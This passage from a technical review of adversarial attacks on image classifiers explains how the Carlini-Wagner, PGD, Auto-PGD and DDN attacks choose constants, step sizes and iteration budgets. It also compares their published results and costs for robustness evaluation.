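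They also checked how much an attacker loses by using the smallest c that succeeds instead of the best c. The resulting distance was within 5% of the best c's distance 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. The distance this attack found with the best c may itself be larger than the true minimum. A program can recover some of the loss without extra computation by keeping the closest success from all its trials, not just the one from the smallest c.

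The range from 0.1 to 1 comes from one set of MNIST experiments. It is not a general recommendation, because the right c depends on the scale of the logits.

### Shortcuts and what they risk

An outer search multiplies the computation an attack needs by the number of trials. Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of c with 10,000 iterations each when they compared loss functions, and most later users have wanted to use less computation. Papernot and colleagues list three settings that control the amount of computation in CleverHans: the number of search steps, the number of iterations per step and the initial c.

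#### Fewer trials and a different starting value

Each trial removed from the search saves a whole run, but the search may then run out of trials before it finds any success, especially when the starting value is far off. The ARES library from THU-ML, a machine-learning group at Tsinghua University, defaults to four search steps of 200 iterations, starting at c = 0.01. If the search multiplies c by ten after each failure, it can reach only c = 10 in four trials. That is enough for the linear example, where the third trial succeeds, but not for the version with logits 100 times smaller, which needs a c of at least 40.

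Starting with a higher c makes an early success more likely but can waste trials reducing it. From c = 100, the linear example takes eight halvings to get below 0.4. If the program stops at its first success, as the L0 and L∞ attacks do, a low start is safer because it avoids the large constants that lead gradient descent to poor solutions.

The starting radius matters less for PGD, since ε is a distance and researchers usually know roughly what range to expect. The harder decision is how to divide a fixed number of iterations among trials. More trials give a finer search but leave fewer iterations for each run, which makes mistaken failures more likely.

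#### A fixed c

Papernot and colleagues suggest speeding up the attack by fixing c, which removes the outer search. Torchattacks, another attack library, does this by default, with c = 1 and 50 iterations. According to its documentation, it omits the binary search because of the time the search takes.

A fixed c can work well if someone has already found a suitable value for the model. Otherwise it can make a vulnerable model look robust. With the linear example's logits divided by 100, an attack with c = 1 stops at a perturbation of length 0.025 and fails, although a perturbation of length 1 would succeed. A simple check is to rerun some of the failures with c ten or a hundred times larger. If many of them now succeed, the first result was mostly due to the choice of c.

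According to the Torchattacks documentation, the default c rarely produces adversarial images and users should set a higher value "like 1", but the default is already 1. When the attack fails, the code returns the original image. A researcher who averages the distances without removing failures would count each one as zero and underestimate the perturbation needed to fool the model.

#### Early stopping

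Early stopping shortens each run but doesn't reduce the number of trials. Torchattacks checks the objective after every tenth of the run and stops if it has risen since the last check. But it adds up the objective over the whole batch, so a rise on a few images can stop the attack on others that are still improving. The objective can also rise temporarily when an image crosses back over the boundary, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that the search has finished.

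Carlini's L0 code stops each run as soon as it succeeds. This suits the L0 attack, which uses each run mainly to decide which pixels to eliminate. In an L2 attack, the same rule would stop the optimiser before the distance term had time to shrink the perturbation.

#### Coarse grids

A grid search tries a fixed list of values without refining the result. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used grids for both attacks. It compared a model of the fruit fly's visual system with artificial networks on the binary task of predicting whether an approaching object will hit or miss the observer. The attacks altered the object's surface texture.

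The outer search for the Carlini-Wagner attack covered six constants from 1 to 100,000, each ten times the previous one, with 150 Adam steps per constant. The search for PGD covered five radii per norm. The L2 radii were 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, measured on the unrestricted variables from which the program computes the texture.

Such wide gaps are a bigger problem for ε than for c if the aim is to find the smallest distance. If an attack fails at 250 and succeeds at 500, the smallest successful ε is known only to within a factor of two, whereas a c well above the smallest that works may still give a small distance. Garcia-Duran and colleagues instead averaged accuracy under PGD over the range of radii. A grid is reasonable for that, though five points give only a rough curve.

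The Carlini-Wagner search kept the smallest perturbation that made the model misclassify at least 80% of the video frames. This rule affects the comparison between models. RAFT, an artificial network that estimates motion, had a mean L2 distance of 4.00 with six rounds of refinement, against 16.10 for the fly model. RAFT looks easier to fool by this measure, but it was more robust under L2 PGD, with an average accuracy of 0.66 against the fly model's 0.38.

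This is probably because the mean covers only runs that met the 80% requirement. If RAFT resisted most attacks, a few easy cases would determine its mean distance. The reported standard deviation of 0.00 is consistent with a single qualifying run. With twelve rounds of refinement, no run qualified. The network may have been very robust, or 150 steps may have been too few. A finer search with longer runs would help distinguish the two.

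#### Moving the search inside the run

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* calls the search for c "an expensive line search" and proposes an attack without c. The attack keeps the perturbation at a set length and adjusts that length after every step, reducing it slightly if the current image is adversarial and increasing it slightly if not. In the linear example, the length would come to oscillate slightly around 1 within a single run. This is a search over ε with one gradient step per trial, so a wrong decision changes the length only slightly and the next steps can correct it.

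## Choosing the step size and searching along the gradient

The gradient gives each iteration of an attack a direction but not a distance, so the attacker also needs a rule for how far to move. One such rule is a line search, which keeps the gradient fixed and tries several distances along it within a single iteration. Papers also use "line search" for the search over c or ε, which repeats the whole attack.

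### How a fixed step fails

Standard PGD uses the same step size α in every iteration. A sign step moves a pixel by α, so K steps can move it by at most Kα. With ε at 8/255, ten steps of 0.5/255 can change a pixel by only 5/255, and the attack searches a smaller ball than the one the researcher reports. This gives a quick check:

K · α > ε

The same check works under L2 if every step has length α. A run that starts from a random point may need to move up to 2ε, because the best point can lie on the opposite side of the ball. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of 2 intensity levels each at ε = 8, for a total of 14 levels, and tested with 20 such steps, for a total of 40. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3. The total of 0.4 is enough for a black or white pixel, which can change in only one direction.

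Passing the check narrowly isn't very reassuring. In the SecML-Torch example, ten steps of 0.02 add up to exactly the radius of 0.2, so a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps.

A step can also be too large. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the target's loss is lowest when one pixel has changed by 0.025. With α = 0.2, the first step is projected back to a change of 0.1. The next step takes the change to −0.1, and the one after that takes it back to 0.1. A step of 2ε always moves a pixel to one of its limits, so the attack jumps between corners of the cube and never reaches a point inside it. With α = 0.01, the change ends up alternating between 0.02 and 0.03. These values are much closer to 0.025, but further iterations don't improve on them.

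Croce and Hein tested three fixed step sizes on published defences, with 100 iterations and five restarts. Even the smallest, ε/10, easily passes the check, since 100 steps cover 10ε. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under PGD with cross-entropy loss and no momentum.

| Network | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
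| "Free" adversarial training | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |

The step size hardly matters for the first network, as long as it isn't huge. For the last two, the huge step works best by far. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss surface so much that following it closely is worse than an "informed random search". So when a large step beats small ones, the model's gradients may be unreliable. With feature scattering, even 57.31% was far too high an estimate of accuracy under attack, since their full set of attacks lowered it to 36.64%.

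### PGD with a line search

Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *secml*, present a Python library that includes PGD-LS, a version of PGD that searches for a new step size in every iteration. The algorithm comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, who wrote it for models with two classes. For a targeted attack, one iteration is

η* = the η that minimises L( Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ − η∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, t) ), t )
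x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ − η*∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, t) )

The attack stops when an iteration barely changes the loss. Demontis and colleagues allowed 20 search steps per iteration and 1,000 iterations per attack, but it typically converged after about 100 iterations.

In the library, *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_pgd_ls* (Biggio) handles the gradient and the constraints, and *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.line_search.c_line_search_bisect* (Biggio) handles the search.

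1. The program computes the gradient, scales it to length 1 and ignores any pixel that the step would push out of the valid range.
2. It tries the shortest permitted step, then keeps doubling the distance until the loss starts to rise or the image leaves the allowed region.
3. It bisects between the last two distances. At each midpoint it computes the loss there and slightly further along, to see whether the loss is still falling.
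4. It moves to the best point found, or stays put if none is better.

Suppose the shortest step is 0.01 and the loss falls until a distance of 0.113, then rises. The program computes the loss at 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. At each of the last four distances, it also computes the loss slightly farther along to see whether the loss is rising. The loss is falling at 0.08 and rising at 0.16, so the minimum lies between them. The program tests 0.12, 0.10 and 0.11 in the same way and moves to 0.11.

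The search takes 15 forward passes, so with the two passes for the gradient, the iteration uses 17 queries. Eleven fixed steps of 0.01 would cover the same distance in 22 queries, 11 of them backward passes. The gap is wider at the library's default resolution of 0.001, where the search needs at most 27 forward passes, or 29 queries in total, while fixed steps of 0.001 would need 226 queries.

However, a fixed step of 0.1 would get almost as far with two queries. Taking many short steps also has an advantage over the search, because each step uses a fresh gradient. If a search takes m forward passes, its iteration uses 2 + m queries and saves computation only if it replaces more than 1 + m/2 ordinary iterations, which means at least nine in the example.

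#### When the search pays

The search is most useful when the gradient changes little along the search path or takes much more computation than a forward pass. A linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, is the ideal case. Its score has the same gradient everywhere, so under L2 a single search can reach the best point in the ball, provided the pixel limits don't interfere. Demontis and colleagues attacked linear support vector machines, ones with smoothly curved boundaries, and neural networks. The search also takes little computation compared with finding the gradient if the attacker can't backpropagate and has to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time. For an MNIST image, that estimate takes at least 784 extra forward passes.

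The case for searching along the gradient is weaker for a neural network on a graphics processor. A backward pass for the input gradient takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, so replacing backward passes with forward passes saves little. The processor is fastest when it handles many images together, but each image needs its own search, and some searches finish sooner than others. The network's loss also has kinks, and bisection can settle on a nearby local minimum and miss a lower one further along.

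PGD-LS doesn't cover L∞, the most common PGD setting, either, because Biggio's code supports only L1 and L2 limits. Under L∞, pixels reach their limits at different step sizes, so the projected path bends and a straight-line search no longer follows it.

Even under L2, the code can't take long steps when the image is at the edge of the ball. It searches there along the line from the current image to the projection of a minimal step. Every point beyond that projection lies outside the ball, so the image moves by at most the minimal step of 0.001. The formula of Demontis and colleagues avoids this problem by projecting every trial point.

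Melis and colleagues say PGD-LS is more efficient because it needs fewer gradient evaluations, but they give no measurements. No published work seems to compare its passes or running time with those of a well-tuned fixed step. SecML's own tutorial, *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet (Computer Vision)*, uses fixed steps to get a race car classified as a tiger. The step size is 0.01 when the attack may change the whole image within an L2 radius of 1.875, and 0.8 when it may change only the licence plate but by any amount. Melis and colleagues adjusted the step sizes so that the attacks converged within 50 iterations, and they recommend plotting the loss to check convergence.

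### Adam's learning rate

The Carlini-Wagner attack leaves the step size to Adam. For each coordinate of w with gradient g, Adam updates two running averages and then takes a step:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²
w ← w − λ · m̂ / (√v̂ + 10⁻⁸)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and λ is the learning rate. If the gradient stays steady, m̂ and √v̂ have the same size and the coordinate moves by about λ. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ shrinks and so does the step, whereas a fixed sign step stays the same length. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam was faster than plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum.

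The attacker still has to choose the learning rate λ, and the right value depends on the number of iterations. In Carlini's code, a black pixel starts at about w = −7.3 and doesn't reach an intensity of 0.1 until w = −1.1. At λ = 0.01 that takes hundreds of iterations, so an attack with 100 iterations needs a higher learning rate. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* limited the Carlini-Wagner attack to 100 iterations and had to tune it again for each dataset, trying five learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and seven values of c.

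### Auto-PGD's halving rule

Auto-PGD starts with very long steps and halves them when progress stalls. Croce and Hein wrote it as an attack that increases an objective f, which in a targeted attack is the negative of the target's loss. Under L∞, the update is a sign step with some momentum:

z = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) )
x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75(z − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25(x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) )

The step size η starts at 2ε. At certain checkpoints, the program halves η if either of these conditions holds:

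- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased f.
- The program did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest value of f has not risen since.

After halving η, the program returns to the best image found so far. It explores the ball with long early steps and refines the best result with shorter ones.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the run, and each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack keeps its first step size beyond iteration 22 only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps succeed. If it halves η at every checkpoint, the step size ends at ε/128.

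Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, using the three step sizes from the table with and without momentum. All the attacks had the same number of iterations and restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with their own loss. This is a demanding test, because a researcher wouldn't know in advance which of the six would work best on a given model. Most of Auto-PGD's losses were to PGD with steps of 2ε. On the feature-scattering network, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 62.03%, while PGD with steps of 2ε reduced it to 57.31%.

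In a second experiment, Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on four robust networks. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every budget from 25 to 1,000 iterations. With a larger budget, Auto-PGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, since the exploratory phase lasted longer. The loss of the fixed-step attacks levelled off early, so more iterations would have raised it little.

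Momentum can't explain why Auto-PGD did better, because the fixed-step attacks used the same momentum. But the experiments don't separate the effect of halving the step from the effect of returning to the best image, and either might account for most of the gain.

### Cosine decay

A schedule can also shorten the steps without looking at the loss. Cosine decay from α₀ to α_min over K iterations sets

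αₖ = α_min + ½(α₀ − α_min)(1 + cos(πk/K))

With α₀ = 1 and α_min = 0.01, the step size is about 0.5 halfway through the run, 0.16 after three quarters and 0.01 at the end. The rule needs no extra passes and gives every image in a batch the same step size, which suits a graphics processor. But the schedule is fixed, so it shortens the steps even if the attack is still making good progress, and can't shorten them early if the attack is bouncing back and forth.

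Cinà and colleagues found that none of the top-ranked attacks in AttackBench used a fixed step, though those attacks differ in other ways too.

### DDN: separating direction from length

On MNIST, the best c for the Carlini-Wagner attack ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so no single value suits every image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm* proposes an attack without c, called DDN. It uses cosine decay for the step size and a separate rule for the perturbation's length.

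DDN starts from δ = 0 with a length of ε = 1. Here ε is the perturbation's current length, not a limit set by the researcher. Each iteration uses g, the gradient of the target's cross-entropy, as follows.

1. Take a step of length αₖ against the gradient: δ ← δ − αₖ · g / ‖g‖₂.
2. If the image before the step already had the label t, set ε ← 0.95ε. Otherwise, set ε ← 1.05ε.
3. Rescale the perturbation to the new length: δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂.
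4. Clip the pixels to the valid range and round them to whole intensity levels.

The program returns the successful image closest to the original. Whether ε grows or shrinks depends only on the label, so it doesn't matter that cross-entropy has no cut-off. As in L2 PGD, the program scales the gradient to length 1, so the gradient's original size doesn't affect the step.

In the earlier linear example, where the smallest successful perturbation has length 1, DDN tries lengths of 1.05, 0.9975, 1.047, 0.995 and so on, alternating between success and failure. Each increase and decrease together multiply the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful lengths slowly approach 1. After 39 iterations, the shortest successful perturbation has length 1.001. The search over ε took seven complete PGD runs to reach 1.0125.

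The length changes by 5% per iteration so that the attack can find the smallest change that a stored image can record, one intensity level in one pixel. This requires shrinking the length from 1 to below 1.5/255 within 100 iterations, or by about 5% each time.

The following table compares targeted attacks, with results averaged over target classes. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean L2 distance of the successful attacks. "4 × 25" means four values of c with 25 iterations each.

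| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 4 × 25 | 96.11%, 2.83 | 99.78%, 0.325 | 99.13%, 4.28 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 1 × 100 | 86.89%, 2.09 | 99.32%, 0.310 | 96.74%, 1.77 |
| DDN, 100 | 100%, 1.98 | 100%, 0.293 | 99.98%, 1.03 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 100%, 1.95 | 100%, 0.280 | 100%, 0.96 |

With 100 iterations, DDN did better than both versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack on all three datasets, even though DDN used the same settings on all of them and the Carlini-Wagner settings had been tuned for each. The difference was greatest for the hardest target of each MNIST image, where DDN always succeeded and the Carlini-Wagner attack with a single c succeeded only 31.7% of the time. With its full budget, the Carlini-Wagner attack found perturbations about 1% smaller than DDN's on MNIST and 4% smaller on CIFAR-10. The full-budget Carlini-Wagner distance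 for ImageNet comes from the original paper, so the comparison in the last column is less exact.

These results support DDN as a whole, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from cosine decay of the step size, because DDN also differs from the Carlini-Wagner attack in its loss, its optimiser and how it controls the perturbation's length.

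## Iteration budgets and the time an attack takes

The number of iterations in a run is only one part of what an attack costs. The other parts multiply it:

passes per image = search steps × iterations × restarts × targets × passes per iteration

The search steps are the trials of the outer search over c or ε, and the number of restarts includes the first run. The last factor is usually 2 because it counts one forward and one backward pass. The product is a maximum because many attacks can stop early.

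The table applies the formula to published settings, leaving out the passes per iteration.

| Setting | Search steps | Iterations | Restarts | Targets | Total iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, comparison of losses | 20 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, comparison with DDN | 9 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 90,000 |
| Mądry and colleagues, heaviest MNIST attack | 1 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 2,000 |
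| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 test | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Durgule | 1 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 60 |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 9 | 180,000 |

Carlini and Wagner used a hundred times as many iterations per image as Mądry and colleagues did in their heaviest attack. But the latter attack tests only one radius. Using a ten-trial search to find the smallest successful ε would raise its total to 20,000 iterations, a tenth of Carlini and Wagner's.

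An attack's label can omit some of the factors that determine its iteration count. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), "PGD-10 × 5" makes five ten-step runs at each of two step sizes, plus a separate one-step attack. The ten-step runs total 100 iterations, not the 50 that the label suggests.

### The cost of attacking every wrong class

A researcher who wants to find the easiest and hardest targets for an image has to run an attack for every incorrect class, which means 9 attacks with ten classes and 999 with a thousand. An attacker who wants one particular label needs only one of these.

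| Iterations per image | One target | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 × 10,000 | 200,000 | 1.8 million | 199.8 million |
| PGD, 100 steps × 20 restarts | 2,000 | 18,000 | 2.0 million |

Sampling 100 target classes, as Carlini and Wagner did on ImageNet, divides the figures in the last column by ten, but the sample will usually miss the easiest and the hardest class.

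If any wrong label will do, a better shortcut is to target only the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Croce and Hein target nine, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of classes. Gowal and colleagues also suggest limiting the targets this way, and they divide a fixed number of restarts among the targets. With 180 restarts and nine wrong classes, each class gets 20.

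Running an attack once against each of several target classes often works better than restarting one untargeted attack the same number of times. Gowal and colleagues tested this on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, giving each attack two runs. On inputs where an adversarial example existed, the untargeted attack succeeded 96.16% of the time, and one run per wrong class always succeeded. When only one of the two wrong classes was within reach, the untargeted attack's success rate fell to 92.39%. Few wrong classes are within reach on a robust model, so the difference matters most on these models, which are the ones researchers most want to test.

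Neural networks showed a similar pattern. Croce and Hein compared five restarts of untargeted Auto-PGD with one run against each of nine target classes. The targeted version gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. On one robust ImageNet model, accuracy was 32.0% under the untargeted attack and 27.7% under the targeted one, even though the targeted attack tried only nine of the 999 wrong classes. But at 100 iterations per run, nine runs take 1.8 times as much computation as five, which may explain some of the gain. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the five untargeted restarts did better despite using fewer iterations, reducing accuracy to 89.75%, compared with 90.57% for the targeted runs.

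Each iteration of an untargeted attack can also take longer when there are more classes. The FAB attack, a minimum-norm method, originally computed a gradient for every class at every step. This is practical with ten classes, but Croce and Hein found that it took too much time and memory on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their targeted version considers only the correct class and one target class at a time.

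### What extra iterations buy

Mądry and colleagues varied both steps and restarts on their robust MNIST network, using untargeted PGD at ε = 0.3.

| Steps | Restarts | Total iterations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The heaviest attack used 50 times as many iterations as the lightest and lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Each doubling of the steps lowered accuracy by about one point, compared with about 0.6 for each doubling of the restarts. Longer runs can't keep this advantage indefinitely, because a run eventually stops improving, and then only a restart can help.

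On CIFAR-10, the first few steps mattered more. A single step of the fast gradient sign method left accuracy at 56.1%, while seven steps of PGD lowered it to 50.0% and twenty steps lowered it to 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues tried other settings for their hardest attack, but none lowered accuracy significantly further.

Later attacks on the CIFAR-10 network they released found few further adversarial examples. The targeted attack by Gowal and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 44.03% at best, and a version with 180,000 iterations per image came within 0.02 points of that. Croce and Hein got 44.04% with AutoAttack, which combines two forms of Auto-PGD, targeted FAB and Square Attack, a gradient-free random search. AutoAttack needs at most 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further forward passes, less than a thirtieth of the passes in the 180,000-iteration attack. On another defence, it came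 within 0.03 points of a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, so combining different attacks can replace many iterations and restarts.

How an attacker divides a small budget also matters. *SDM* (2026) compared several attacks on one defended CIFAR-10 network with totals of 10 to 1,000 iterations. Auto-PGD did badly at 20 iterations or fewer, and its results settled only after 500. But the experiment always gave it at least five restarts, so a total of 20 meant five runs of four steps each. Auto-PGD relies on long early steps followed by shorter ones, and four steps leave almost no room for either. One run of 20 steps might have done much better. (The "C&W" attack in this experiment has a radius and a step size, so it is evidently PGD with margin loss. Its similar cost per run reveals nothing about the cost of the Carlini-Wagner attack.)

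Restarts can weaken an attack when the total number of queries is fixed. Cinà and colleagues found that one library's version of Auto-PGD ranked among the worst L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, although the original code ranked among the best. The library used five starts at each radius where the original used one, so it ran out of queries before trying the smaller radii.

Gowal and colleagues say it is unclear how best to divide limited computation between steps and restarts. Their rule of thumb is to tune the optimiser, loss and step size with a single start, then use any remaining computation for restarts.

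The only evidence on how many iterations the Carlini-Wagner attack needs is a footnote, in which Carlini and Wagner report that Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. They ran 10,000 for completeness. The optimum is presumably the best result their own optimiser reached, since nobody knows the true minimum. Stopping at 1,000 would have cut the loss comparison from 200,000 iterations per image and target to 20,000, but about one run in twelve would have given noticeably worse results.

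#### Checking whether a run was long enough

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the original budget was too small. They also suggest plotting success against iterations for at least a few inputs to see where the curve flattens.

This test can detect a run that ended too soon, but not one that is stuck. On a defensively distilled network, an attack whose gradient rounds to zero passes the test because it does just as badly after 10,000 iterations as after 100. Ordinary PGD with a fixed step size has a milder form of this problem, so Croce and Hein call it misleading to judge an attack's strength by its number of iterations. A flat curve is good evidence only if changing the loss, step size or starting point doesn't lower it further.

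### Why iterations, passes and seconds can disagree

Comparing two attacks by iterations, passes or running time can favor different attacks. Suppose one attack uses 100 iterations of three passes each and another uses 120 iterations of two. The first has fewer iterations but needs 300 passes, against 240 for the second. It may still finish sooner if its code handles many images at once and the other's handles one at a time.

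Cinà and colleagues found Carlini-Wagner code that does make the third pass. A program can get the gradient of the margin loss by subtracting the two logits and backpropagating once, but this code backpropagates through each logit separately and subtracts the results. That takes 50% more passes per iteration without making the attack stronger. Equal pass counts don't guarantee equal times either, since their timings for similar attacks from different libraries differed by a factor of more than two.

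Batching can make a larger difference. Carlini and Wagner ran hundreds of L2 attacks at once on a graphics processor, which made their program 10 to 100 times faster, but they didn't batch their L0 and L∞ attacks. They also made an existing implementation of the Jacobian-based attack 50 times faster without affecting its accuracy. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than this improved version but significantly faster than the original, so whether it was the faster attack depended on which version they compared it with.

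For this reason they withheld exact running times, writing that "an unfair comparison is worse than no comparison", but they gave rough ratios. Their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than the iterated gradient sign method, a close relative of PGD. These ratios are no larger than the speed-up from batching alone, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the algorithm and how much from the quality of the code.

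Early stopping makes the planned number of iterations a poor guide to the actual number. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* reports running the Carlini-Wagner attack with nine search steps of up to 10,000 iterations each. The attack computed an average of 54,007 of the 90,000 planned gradients on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. Running times rose as the gradient counts fell, from 14 minutes for 1,000 MNIST images to more than 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, because each gradient takes far longer to compute on the larger network.

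### How fast DDN is

*Decoupling Direction and Norm* has the most useful timings. It compares the Carlini-Wagner attack with DDN, which adjusts the perturbation's length after every step and so needs no search over c. Both attacks ran untargeted on 1,000 images per dataset, in the same software and on the same GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Each cell gives the mean L2 distance of the successful attacks and the total time in seconds.

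| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 4 × 25 | 1.74, 1.7 s | 0.192, 3.0 s | 1.58, 379 s |
| Carlini-Wagner, 1 × 100 | 1.59, 1.7 s | 0.173, 4.6 s | 0.99, 287 s |
| DDN, 100 | 1.46, 1.5 s | 0.150, 4.7 s | 0.38, 594 s |
| DDN, 1,000 | 1.42, 14.9 s | 0.148, 47.6 s | 0.36, 5,934 s |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 1.40, 857 s | 0.154, 1,793 s | 0.47, 127,756 s |

Every attack in the table succeeded on at least 99.4% of images. With a budget of 100 iterations, DDN found smaller perturbations than either version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on all three datasets. On ImageNet, DDN took about twice as long as the version with a single c, which stopped after computing an average of 48 gradients, but DDN's perturbations were less than half as large.

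DDN with 100 iterations was about 570 times faster than the full Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, 380 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 215 times faster on ImageNet. Its mean distance was 4% larger on MNIST and 3% smaller on CIFAR-10. DDN was faster because it needed far fewer iterations, though each took almost as long as a Carlini-Wagner iteration. For both attacks, the total time divided by the number of gradients was about six seconds for the 1,000 ImageNet images and about a twentieth of a second on CIFAR-10.

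On ImageNet, DDN's lead in distance is less certain than its lead in speed. The full Carlini-Wagner attack averaged a distance of 0.47 in this comparison, but Carlini and Wagner reported 0.32 for their own untargeted attacks on Inception v3, with a different sample of images. That is lower than DDN's 0.36 after 1,000 iterations. The early stopping or some other detail of the newer implementation may have weakened the Carlini-Wagner attack.

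In the targeted experiments on ImageNet, DDN also achieved a smaller mean distance than Carlini and Wagner had published, with 0.90 after 300 iterations compared with their 0.96. For the hardest of the sampled targets, DDN's distance after 1,000 iterations was 1.22, compared with their 2.22.

*Decoupling Direction and Norm* didn't rerun the full Carlini-Wagner attack for this comparison, probably because running it on multiple targets would have taken too long. With 100 targets for each of 1,000 images, the experiment required 100,000 attacks. At the speed of the untargeted runs, the full Carlini-Wagner attack would have taken 148 days on the card, and DDN with 100 iterations would have taken less than 17 hours.

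### Matching the budget to the purpose

#### Adversarial training

Training needs the smallest iteration budget because the attack runs again for every batch of images. An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass. Mądry and colleagues added seven PGD steps per update on CIFAR-10, which meant 16 passes instead of 2, or roughly eight times as much computation. On MNIST, a much smaller problem, they used 40 steps, so each update took about 41 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

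A modest attack is enough in adversarial training because it only has to supply useful training images, not measure robustness, and it runs on each image again in the next round. The budget can still be too small. Single-step training, for example, failed completely against PGD.

DDN makes minimum-norm attacks fast enough to use in training, though 100 iterations per update still require a lot of computation. *Decoupling Direction and Norm* reduced the computation on CIFAR-10 by training on ordinary images for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and using DDN only for the last 30. At the speeds in the table, attacking all 50,000 training images in each of those 30 epochs would take about two hours with DDN and 31 days with the full Carlini-Wagner attack. Both figures are too low because the trained network was larger than the one used for the timings, but their ratio explains why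 the full attack was impractical.

The DDN-trained network kept 67.6% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. This is a good result for DDN training, but the comparison overstates its advantage because Mądry and colleagues had trained their network against L∞ attacks.

#### Comparing models and final evaluation

A small budget can be enough to rank models by robustness. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* ranked 20 networks using ten-step PGD with one restart and with five. The correlation between the two rankings was above 0.97, where 1 would mean identical orders. This supports using a small budget to choose which models to study further. It doesn't show that the measured accuracies are right, and a network that disrupts PGD's gradients could rank too high with any number of restarts.

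A final evaluation needs more iterations. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations when ε is 8 intensity levels and the step size is 1. Larger radii and smaller steps require more, and one case they cite needed a million. They also report that using at least ten random starts has worked well. Durgule uses 60 iterations and describes PGD with such settings as a strong benchmark, but that number is on the low side by these standards.

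To test a model at one radius, a sensible plan is about ten runs of several hundred iterations each, spread over restarts or likely targets and using more than one loss. To find the smallest distance, DDN with 1,000 iterations is a reasonable first attack. The researcher can then run the full Carlini-Wagner attack on a sample of the images, since it still found slightly smaller perturbations on MNIST. Either way, the researcher should rerun some of the failed attacks with twice as many iterations before reporting a result.

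#### Real attackers

The time an attack takes seldom protects a model whose parameters the attacker has. Carlini and Wagner found that none of their attacks took longer than a few minutes on any one input. Later timings are similar, at about two minutes per ImageNet photograph for the full attack on a 2017 graphics card. An attacker may need only one image and one target, but a researcher who tests 10,000 photographs at that rate needs about two weeks, so a slow attack mostly hinders the people evaluating the model.

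Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000, and they advise evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" opponent. The number of queries in a black-box attack, which can exceed 100,000, is a more serious obstacle. Each query goes through a system run by the model's owner, who can charge for it, limit the rate or notice the pattern.

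## Experiments that ran both attacks

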